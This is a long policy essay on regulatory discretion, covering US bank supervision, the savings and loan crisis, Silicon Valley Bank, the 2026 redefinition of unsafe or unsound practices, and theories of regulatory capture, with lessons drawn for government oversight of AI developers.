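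Rate-setters also had repeated cases. American utilities typically return to their regulators about every three years, and the commissions publish their decisions, which let Rode and Fischbeck notice a drift that no single decision would have revealed. AI developers release important models more often than that, so an oversight body that issued a written decision on each release would soon accumulate precedents. Those precedents would become outdated quickly, but the gas commission changed its whole method in 1960 and continued to regulate.

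Feedback is a harder problem for AI oversight bodies. The effect of setting a rate too low soon shows in a company's accounts, but a regulator who wrongly approves an AI model may see no sign of the mistake until it causes a disaster years later.

Rate cases also had opponents with the money to contest them. Cleveland and Akron had gas customers to protect and could pay lawyers. In the Permian case, California's utilities commission, several of its cities and the gas distributors opposed 336 producers. Many states now also pay a consumer advocate to oppose utilities. Opposition seems to help customers. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that regulators allowed returns about 0.3 percentage points lower in cases that went to a full hearing than in those the parties settled. Rode and Fischbeck found a much smaller difference after controlling for other factors, and in both studies the difference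 may partly reflect utilities settling the cases they expected to win.

When American officials review an AI model, the developer and the government are usually the only parties. CAISSI has the expertise to argue the other side, but it has little money and no hearing in which to argue. Rival developers would have the knowledge and the money, but they would gain from delaying a competitor. The nearest equivalent to Cleveland may be organisations that would bear the losses from an accident, such as hospitals, banks and insurers. They would need access to the test results, and some would need financial help to interpret them.

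## Discretion exercised in secret: bank supervision

American bank supervisors, like utility commissions, apply open standards to the same companies year after year, but they keep most of their judgements secret. The public usually learns what examiners thought of a bank only after it has failed.

Supervisors have a good reason for secrecy. Banks lend out money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so news that an examiner doubts a bank could start a run that destroys it. But secrecy also shields supervisors who see a problem and do too little about it, and that has been expensive at least twice, in the 1980s and in 2023.

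### How supervision works

Three federal agencies supervise American commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. A bank with a state charter has a state supervisor and a federal one, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits.

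Examiners visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small. They read loan files, check the figures in its quarterly reports and question its managers. Then they score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1, the best, to 5, and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. The rating system is called CAMELS, after the initials of the six components. A bad score can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from merging or opening branches.

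When examiners find a problem, they often start with a "matter requiring attention", a private warning to the bank's board that the bank must correct the problem. They can also ask the board to sign a private memorandum of understanding. Formal steps, most of them public, include cease-and-desist orders, fines, the removal of managers and the loss of deposit insurance.

The agencies treat examination reports as their own property, and a bank generally needs permission to show one to an outsider. In summer 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to drop that requirement in some circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). A bank can appeal a warning within the agency, but the same agency will examine it again a year later. The bank therefore has much the same reason to give in quietly as Paramount had when it needed the FCC's approval.

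One of the two main open standards Congress gave the agencies requires them to consider the "convenience and needs" of the community when a bank applies for deposit insurance or a merger. Under a related law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, examiners rate how well a bank serves its whole area, including poorer neighbourhoods. The agencies have had to publish these ratings since 1990, so local groups can use them to oppose a merger, which they can't do with confidential CAMELS scores. But nearly every bank passes, so the published ratings aren't very informative.

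### What counts as "unsafe or unsound"

The other standard governs enforcement. Before 1966, the regulator of savings and loan associations, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, could punish a badly run association only by expelling it from the federal system or seizing it. Both were too harsh for ordinary mismanagement, so Congress let supervisors order an institution to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice". (The export order against Anthropic had a similar defect, since it could only switch off foreign access to a model or restore it.)

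Some members of Congress complained that the phrase gave supervisors unlimited authority. In reply, the bill's backers read a definition by John Horne, the board's chairman, into the record of both houses. Horne defined the phrase as covering any action, or failure to act, that was "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that could, if continued, cause "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. His definition also relied on open phrases, but he gave examples, such as paying excessive dividends, ignoring whether borrowers could repay and holding too little cash.

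The courts soon disagreed about how far it went. The best-known case is the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981). For more than three years, a Louisiana savings association had promised borrowers interest calculated on a 365-day year but charged them on a 360-day year, which raised an 8 percent rate to about 8.11 percent. Only one of more than 400 borrowers noticed. The board ordered refunds, reasoning that the association risked having to repay the money and losing the public's confidence.

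The court threw out the order. It limited the phrase to practices with "a reasonably direct effect on an association's financial soundness", and it distinguished customers who doubt that a bank can repay them from those who think its contracts are unfair. The judges warned that counting the second kind of doubt would lead to "open-ended supervision". Like the Supreme Court in the *Hope* gas case, they used the law's purpose to rule out some considerations. The drawback was that a regulator that had found overcharging had to leave it to other laws.

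The OCC's *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action* (2014) surveyed how courts had interpreted "unsafe or unsound practice" since 1966. The Third and Fifth Circuits had read the phrase narrowly. The Second, Eighth and Eleventh had followed the Horne standard, and the Seventh, Ninth and Tenth had discussed a narrower test without deciding a case on it. The D.C. Circuit had varied its test, and in recent cases had considered whether a practice posed a "reasonably foreseeable" undue risk. The same conduct could therefore be an unsafe practice in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, but not in Texas, which is in the Fifth.

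That decision concerned the former head of a Dallas bank, whom OCC lawyers accused of letting merchants deposit unsigned cheques without proper controls. The Comptroller, Thomas Curry, rejected *Gulf Federal*. He argued that Horne's words covered practices that did not threaten a bank's survival, and that Congress had since let the agencies order restitution to customers, which would make little sense if harm to customers didn't count. Curry then dismissed the charges because sending the case back to the judge would have taken too long. The banker had no reason to appeal, so no court reviewed the Comptroller's reading.

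### One bank, two supervisors

In broadcasting, two commissioners could plausibly choose different winners under the same licensing criteria. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measures how much judgments in banking depend on who makes them, using a rule that makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks.

Normally a bank can choose its supervisor by choosing its charter, so a difference in ratings might reflect the kind of bank each supervisor attracts. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous supervisors began to scrutinise it more closely. The rotation, which Congress encouraged in 1994 to reduce paperwork, avoids this problem because supervisors take turns on a fixed schedule, whatever state the bank is in. The researchers compared the ratings each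 bank received from the two kinds of supervisor between 1996 and 2010, on the same five-point scale.

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of the downgrades, against 38 percent for the states, and 69 percent of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. Switching from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's overall rating by about a third of the rating's usual variation within one bank. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the component that depends most on judgement.

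Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision, although their lending did not slow. The researchers found that state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones where local unemployment was high and where the state had less money and fewer skilled staff for supervision. They found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

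These results don't prove that the federal rating was the right one, but banks with a wider gap between their two sets of ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and states with lenient supervisors had more failures. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes that the inconsistency makes regulation less effective. The 2014 abstract softens this to "may", which is safer because a weak local economy could cause both lenient ratings and bank failures.

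The finding about local economies applies to AI too. California has one of the most detailed American laws on frontier developers, and most of those developers have their headquarters and many of their staff there.

### Forbearance and the savings and loan crisis

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act on a problem it knows about. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made fixed-rate mortgages of up to thirty years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent and still open, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

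The thrifts' regulator, Horne's old board, lowered its capital requirements and allowed accounting methods that made weak thrifts look healthier. Its motive was understandable, since closing every insolvent thrift in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion and the deposit insurance fund held $6.3 billion. Interest rates were falling, and some thrifts did recover.

The others had a strong incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and its assets are worth $95 million. If the regulator closes it now, the insurer loses $5 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners might put its money into a property scheme with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. If the scheme succeeds, they keep $5 million, and if it fails, the insurer pays $25 million. The scheme loses money on average, but the owners have nothing left to lose. By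 waiting, the regulator raises the insurer's expected loss from $5 million to $12.5 million.

| Year | Thrifts that failed | Estimated cost of those failures | Insolvent thrifts still open at year end | Assets of those thrifts | Insurance fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 73 | $1.5bn | 415 | $220bn | $6.3bn |
| 1985 | 54 | $7.4bn | 705 | $358bn | $4.6bn |
| 1986 | 65 | $9.1bn | 672 | $343bn | −$6.3bn |
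| 1987 | 59 | $5.7bn | 672 | $354bn | −$13.7bn |
| 1988 | 190 | $46.7bn | 508 | $297bn | −$75.0bn |

In 1982 a failed thrift cost the insurer about 7 cents for each dollar of its assets, and by 1988 it cost 48 cents. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* compares the eventual total of about $160 billion with the $25 billion of early 1983. Waiting accounts for only part of the difference, because a property slump would have hurt many thrifts anyway. An entry on the economics website Econlib puts the direct cost to taxpayers at $124 billion by the end of 2004, with about another $30 billion from levies on healthy thrifts and banks.

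This could happen without anyone at the board breaking the law, because the board's mandate allowed it to act against unsafe practices but did not require it to. Each year, the board could reasonably hope that the next would be better.

### The tripwires of 1991

Congress replaced some of this discretion with rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 created prompt corrective action, whose stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. It sorts banks into five tiers by capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer suffer any. Supervisors must respond when a bank drops to a lower tier.

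The system uses several ratios, and the table gives two of them. The first is total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. The second is the leverage ratio, which compares the strongest form of capital with unweighted assets.

| Tier | Total risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
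| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisor must do more, such as order a share sale or merger, or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Supervisor must generally close the bank within 90 days |

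Supervisors can extend the 90 days with the FDIC's agreement, but after about nine months they must close the bank unless it is solvent and recovering. The 1991 Act also requires an inspector general to review any failure that costs the insurance fund a large sum and to publish the findings. This reveals what was kept secret without risking a run, because the bank has already closed. Governments could do the same for AI by keeping an institute's test results private until a serious incident, then having an outside inspector publish what the testers had known.

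The first severe test came when 322 banks failed between 2008 and 2010. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results. It found that every failed bank that had gone through the process because its capital had fallen cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses at failed banks that had skipped the process.

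The main reason is that capital falls late. A bank's loans go bad before it writes them down, and only the write-down reduces its capital. Poor earnings, bad loans and heavy lending to one industry give earlier warnings, and the auditors suggested adding triggers based on them. Capital is also a poor guide to whether a bank can survive a run. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, still counted as well capitalised when it failed in September 2008. A congressional investigation largely blamed delayed action by two supervisors that disagreed, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC.

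Supervisors can also distort the measurement of a bank's capital. In May 2008 a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived before the end of March. That kept the bank in the top capital tier, where it could take deposits through brokers without asking the FDIC for permission. IndyMac failed in July, at a cost to the insurance fund of more than $10 billion.

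The tripwires did help with the problem Congress designed them for, since supervisors no longer left hundreds of insolvent institutions open for years. The main lesson for AI is that tripwires can trigger too late. A count of accidents would give warning as late as a capital ratio does, because it rises only after someone gets hurt. Tests of dangerous abilities could give earlier warning, and so could the amount of computation used in training, which several AI laws already use as a threshold.

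### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its shareholders' equity. The capital ratios ignored those losses, so the bank stayed in the top capital tier and triggered no automatic intervention. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when supervisors closed the bank. The FDIC initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

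In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed that March, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they did not issue a finding on them until November 2022. They had rated its management satisfactory until 2021. In summer 2022 they lowered the rating and started to prepare a private enforcement agreement, which they had not finished when the bank failed.

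The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also a change in the Federal Reserve's attitude and the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter regulation and so had reason to stress this, but his opinions don't affect the dates of the warnings.

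The examiners had the information and authority to act. Any of them could have argued that betting a bank on low interest rates was unsafe or unsound, even under the narrow test in *Gulf Federal*. But nothing required anyone to move from a warning to an order after six months, or after the tenth unresolved warning. Because the warnings were secret, no depositor or journalist could ask why nobody had.

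### The redefinition of 2026

The OCC and the FDIC concluded that examiners had been focusing on the wrong things. On 27 August 2026 they issued *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a rule that defines the 1966 phrase for the first time in a binding regulation. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), and covers about 3,700 institutions. The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

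| Test | How probable the harm must be | What kind of harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Horne, 1966 | Possible | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds |
| *Gulf Federal*, 1981 | Possible, with a reasonably direct effect | Harm to the institution's financial soundness |
| Unsafe or unsound practice, 2026 | Likely, or it has already happened | Material harm to the institution's finances; for future harm, also a material risk of loss to the insurance fund |
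| Private warning, 2026 | Reasonable to expect under current or foreseeable conditions, or it has already happened | The same, or an actual violation of banking law |

Under all four tests, the practice must also be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, unless the bank has broken the law.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that rising interest rates will cut the value of a bank's bonds enough to wipe out a third of its capital. Under Horne's definition, and probably under *Gulf Federal*, she could seek an order. Under the new rule, she could send a private warning if the rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable, but a one-in-five chance is probably not "likely", so she could not seek an order on this ground.

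Supporters of the rule argued that a high share of examiners' findings concerned paperwork and procedure, and that private warnings had become a way to make policy bank by bank without public rulemaking. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said the change focuses oversight and does not water it down, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 200 years of savings to pay for one failure as costly as Silicon Valley Bank's.

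Opponents replied that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely, and that the rule neglects improbable but severe dangers. They also saw weak procedures as an early sign of financial trouble. In a comment letter to the FDIC, Sufranski defended Horne's definition and argued that replacing it with the *Gulf Federal* reading would be unlawful. Sanneh (2026) observed in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing their own risks.

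The agencies answered that examiners can issue a warning at a lower probability than an order requires. They argued that a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so the new test would have allowed a warning to Silicon Valley Bank. That is true, but the bank already had 31 warnings. Under the new rule, a bank's failure to fix a problem after a warning is not by itself an unsafe practice. Examiners may also make informal "observations", but they can't turn one into a warning just because the bank has ignored it for years. The rule may well shorten the list of findings so that the serious ones stand out, but it doesn't make examiners follow up on them.

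The agencies also left much of the test open. Flagstar Bank complained that the agencies had not defined "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that their explanation was circular. They declined to list the standards, put a percentage on "likely" or set a number for "material", and left all three to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". Refusing a percentage was reasonable, because nobody can calculate a bank's chance of failure precisely. But the standard, though narrower, is still open, and examiners will still apply it mostly in private.

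The opponents' point about improbable but severe dangers is even stronger for AI. Suppose testers found a one-in-fifty chance that a new model would help someone cause more than 50 deaths, a harm that California's law counts as catastrophic. An AI oversight body that could act only on "likely" harm would have to allow the release.

### Dropping reputation risk

The same two agencies had already issued a rule in April 2026 that bars them from criticising a bank because of "reputation risk", meaning bad publicity for reasons not clearly and directly related to the bank's financial condition (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). The rule took effect on 9 June. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar ban in February, and in June it joined the other agencies in deleting mentions of reputation risk from shared documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove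 additional references to reputation risk*, 2026).

Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk* (2026) explains that the agencies acted because they had no clear evidence that protecting banks' reputations had prevented losses, and because they concluded that reputation risk does not predict failures. Supporters of the change also feared that examiners were using reputation risk to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers, and secrecy made that fear hard to confirm or dismiss. The case against the ban is that banks depend on confidence, and bad publicity can cause withdrawals before it affects any financial ratio.

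The agencies have the better argument, mainly because the ban still lets examiners act when the publicity concerns a bank's finances. The court in *Gulf Federal* drew almost the same line in 1981. "Reputation" was probably the easiest of the vague terms in bank supervision for officials to use to act on their personal dislikes, as the Federal Radio Commission did with "public interest" when it took away Robert Shuler's licence.

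### Ranked objectives in Britain

American bank supervisors have never had a ranked list of objectives, but British supervisors have had one since 2013. Before then, the Financial Services Authority had several objectives of equal standing and a duty to consider the country's competitive position. After the rescues of Northern Rock, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, Parliament divided the authority's work and gave the supervision of banks and insurers to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England.

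The PRA's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises. By statute, it should do this mainly by trying to protect the stability of the British financial system, including from the effects of a firm's failure. This wording is useful because it makes clear that the PRA need not prevent every failure. For insurers, the PRA must also help protect policyholders. Parliament added effective competition as a secondary objective from 2014, and the economy's growth and international competitiveness in 2023.

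The secondary objectives apply only while the PRA is advancing a primary one, and only as far as is reasonably possible. If two capital rules would make banks equally safe, the PRA should pick the one that makes it easier for new banks to compete. It may not pick a rule that fails to promote safety, even if the rule would attract business to London. Parliament instead added new concerns to the principal objective of Ofgem, the energy regulator, until that objective itself contained conflicting aims.

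In practice safety is a matter of degree, and the secondary objectives can influence how much is enough. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the last part of a set of international capital rules by a year, to January 2027, because it was unclear what the United States would do. It cited competitiveness and growth among its reasons. The delay was defensible because British banks already had plenty of capital. Ranking safety first did not settle whether to delay, but it meant that the PRA had to justify the delay as consistent with safety, and outsiders could challenge it on those terms.

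Most AI oversight bodies, including the EU's AI Office and the American testing centre, have unranked aims. With a ranking like the PRA's, an official could choose the cheaper of two equally effective safeguards but could not accept an inadequate one so that a developer could launch sooner. The official would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate.

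## Capture: when a regulator serves the industry it oversees

A regulator whose mandate doesn't define the public interest has to look elsewhere for a definition, and it usually hears most from the companies it regulates. Critics have long suspected that vague mandates cause capture for this reason. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the US Justice Department, who told senators in 1975 that agencies had generally received broad discretion and generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated. The political scientist Theodore Lowi had made a similar argument in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), and wanted courts to strike down laws that delegated power without clear standards.

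The classic studies of capture give this claim less support than people often assume, because most of them blame something else.

### The railroads and their commission

An agency needs political supporters to protect its budget and powers. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, used this idea to explain why the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had, in his view, come to work for the railroads. At first the ICC depended on farmers and shippers, who had pressed for its creation in 1887 because railroads overcharged them. In 1911 it rejected the railroads' first request for a general rate increase, and it granted little over the next few years. By the 1920s the worst abuses were over and farmers and shippers were losing interest in the ICC. The railroads still cared a great deal about it, so it turned to them for support.

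The railroads opposed nearly every attempt to reorganise the ICC or move its functions elsewhere. In 1950 President Truman proposed similar reorganisations of six commissions. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. It let the plans for two other commissions go through, but it rejected the FCC plan on the same day as the ICC's, so railroad lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

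Huntington argued that the railroads got generous rates in return. He compared an index of freight rates with one of wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913.

| Year | Freight rates | Wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 |

Congress had ordered at least some of the ICC's generosity, because the Transportation Act of 1920 required the ICC to set rates that would earn the railroads as a whole a fair return. The gap up to 1945 was therefore not simply a measure of "the price of railroad support", as he called it. The gap had also disappeared by 1950, when the ICC was supposedly as dependent on the railroads as ever.

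In 1932 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) wrote that shippers had shown almost no demand for regulation of trucking charges. The demand came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum charges for trucks and had little interest in maximum ones. The ICC endorsed regulation that year, and Congress passed it in 1935 over the objections of farm organisations. According to the Cato Institute, railroad pressure and lawsuits had also been the chief forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931.

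In 1939 the Maritime Commission, which regulated coastal shipping, counted 28 recent cases in which railroads had asked for exemptions that would help them compete with ships. The ICC had granted 25 of them at least in part. But the Maritime Commission was not neutral. In a fight over Florida's citrus traffic, the two agencies took turns cutting rates for the carriers they regulated.

Huntington complained that the ICC ignored its mandate, not that the mandate was vague. In 1940 Congress had specifically told the ICC to provide "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation". He proposed abolishing it as an independent agency and putting separate rail, road and water commissions under the Secretary of Commerce, who had to answer to more than one industry. A critic named Williams objected to this transfer, though Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams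 had not defended the ICC's existence. The objection still matters because a president can more easily control a commission that a cabinet secretary directs.

Marver Bernstein extended the argument to other agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described a life cycle in which a public campaign creates a commission after years of struggle, and the commission starts out aggressive, settles down once the public stops paying attention, and in old age mainly protects the industry. Vague objectives contribute to this decline because they leave a young commission unsure of its powers while it faces experienced company lawyers. But the main cause is the public's loss of interest, which a more exact statute would not prevent.

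The life cycle has not held up well as a general law. Weingast (1978) compared Congress's funding of several agencies with the predictions of different theories of regulation. He found, tentatively, that groups other than producers influenced the agencies in ways that neither the life cycle nor a theory of deliberate cartels could explain.

### Stigler's trucks

The economist George Stigler went further than Bernstein by denying that regulators usually start out on the public's side. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that an industry normally acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. According to Chicago Booth, the business school at his university, he had argued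 in the early 1960s that regulation mostly had little effect, but changed his mind as evidence accumulated.

Stigler thought industries would rather have protection from new competitors than cash. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies if new refineries could not have opened to claim a share.

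Stigler tested the theory of regulatory capture on the limits that every state had placed on the weight of trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks mainly threatened railroads on short journeys, so he expected strict limits where the average rail journey was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where more of the highways were well surfaced. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states, and each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Stigler described all three as significant, but the effect of road quality on six-wheel limits was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

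This is decent evidence that economic interests influenced the limits, but weaker evidence of capture. Long rail journeys were common in large, thinly populated states, which may have wanted heavy trucks for their own reasons. The regulated industry, trucking, lost to a competitor, the railroads, and farmers did well where they had many trucks. As Carpenter and Moss note, legislatures set most of these limits themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how agencies use discretion.

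Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, amended the theory in 1976. His regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profit and falls as the price rises. Suppose customers would buy 100 units of a service if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and each unit costs $20 to supply. The industry's profit peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. Cutting the price to $55 costs the industry $25 in profit and makes customers about $212 better off, so even a regulator who cares far more about the industry than about its customers will make that cut. Each further cut costs the industry more, and going from $40 to $35 costs it $225 while benefiting customers by about $312. The regulator stops at the price where another dollar off would lose as much support from the industry as it would win from customers. That price depends on how well each side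 is organised.

Peltzman's version fits the facts better, since regulators have let few industries charge whatever they liked. He also predicted that regulators would favour producers in slumps and consumers in booms. That could explain why the ICC held freight rates up in 1932, after wholesale prices had fallen by more than 30 percent in three years, even if it had no special loyalty to railroads.

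### What would prove capture

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. They would accept a claim of capture only if it meets three conditions:

- It gives an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
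- It shows that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's.
- It shows that the industry acted deliberately to cause the move, and effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

A famous letter about the ICC fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the ICC's abolition, because the commission would grow more sympathetic to the railroads with age and satisfy the public with supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it contains only one man's prediction. Huntington's trucking evidence comes much closer to meeting the third condition, because it documents what railroads asked for, whom they lobbied and what they got.

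Carpenter and Moss admit that industry's intentions are hard to document and that their standard will miss some real cases. They accept that risk because critics who diagnose capture too easily tend to recommend abolishing the regulation. They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. Most recent complaints are of this kind, including those about bank supervisors who left known problems alone before 2008.

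An open mandate makes the first condition much harder to meet. A critic of the ICC could compare its decisions with the standard of "fair and impartial regulation of all modes". The early radio commission had no such standard, so its critics had to supply a theory of what listeners deserved. *Restoring Historical Understandings of the “Public Interest” Standard of American Broadcasting* (Lefevre-Gonzalez, 2013) describes two historians who did so. Willard Rowland argued that by the early 1920s regulated industries had already made "public interest" mean something close to their own needs. Robert McChesney argued that large broadcasters used the years between the 1927 and 1934 Acts to entrench a system of commercial networks.

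The broadcasters lobbied the commission, and in August 1928 it reallocated frequencies in their favour. As a result, many non-profit stations lost their licences or much of their airtime. But the commissioners had another reason to favour commercial stations, since Congress had provided no money for broadcasting and advertising paid for it. It is hard to establish whether they would have decided differently without the lobbying. The vague phrase made the commission's choice easy to defend, whatever the reason for it.

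### Three cases that separate vagueness from other causes

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two conflicting jobs. The AEC had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations in a way that protected public health and safety. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a worst-case reactor accident would kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s raised the estimate to about 45,000, but the AEC did not release it until 1973. In hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, scientists from government laboratories disclosed doubts about the AEC's safety criteria.

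The AEC looked captured, but it fails the third condition because the pressure to promote nuclear power came from its mandate, not from the industry. In the 1950s the government was urging hesitant utilities to build reactors, and Congress had to limit their liability for accidents before they would agree. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving promotion to one new body and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC inherited the test for a licence, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which is about as open as "public interest". If the wording of the test had been the problem, the split would not have helped.

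Moving nuclear regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably helped, though less than supporters hoped. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy survived at the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and a new statute could not immediately change how they worked.

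Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) the closest case to proven capture. A 1938 law let it decide which airlines could fly which routes, according to "public convenience and necessity". By 1971, as Stigler observed, it had not let any new company become a major national airline. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic market and granted none. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as the slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington. The CAB regulated the Boston flight but not the Los Angeles one, which stayed within California.

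The CAB then began to relax its policies under John Robson, whom President Ford appointed chairman in 1975. Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter appointed in 1977, let airlines cut fares steeply and opened routes to more competitors, although most of the large airlines opposed deregulation. By the time Congress abolished most of the controls in October 1978, the board had already loosened many of them under the old standard.

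The same open mandate therefore allowed forty years of protection that benefited the industry, and then let new chairmen reverse the policy without waiting for Congress. The 1938 law also had some promotional aims, so part of the protection may have reflected what Congress wanted. Carpenter and Moss conclude that even in this case, proof that the airlines themselves were responsible remains elusive.

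The rules in the third case were precise. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so could compete with the railroad between them, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one station, and so brought the railroad business. Stigler thought the railroads' part in this was incontrovertible. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas limits in *Sproles v. Binford* (1932), accepting that the state had an interest in keeping its railroads in use. The weight limits set by the legislature favoured the railroads directly, so officials had no discretion to abuse.

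Industries can evidently get what they want from a vague mandate or an exact one, and either can cost consumers a lot. The FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, cites an estimate by Winston and colleagues (1990) that federal deregulation of railroads and trucking was worth more than $16 billion a year to consumers, in 1988 dollars. Congress had created the old system through a mix of open standards and detailed provisions.

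### The revolving door

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that American bank regulators left for the private sector more often when enforcement was intense. The study used the online CVs of roughly 35,000 current and former regulators to compare moves in and out of regulatory jobs with the number of enforcement actions in each state. Moves into regulatory jobs also rose with enforcement. If regulators go easy on companies that might hire them, as many people assume, departures should be most common when enforcement is lax.

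That finding is hard to square with the theory that regulators do banks favours in return for jobs. It fits a theory called regulatory schooling, in which banks hire former regulators because they understand the rules. Schooling can also do harm, since officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to keep the rules complicated. The study also measures moves between regulators and banks across whole states, so it could easily miss an examiner who did one bank a favour.

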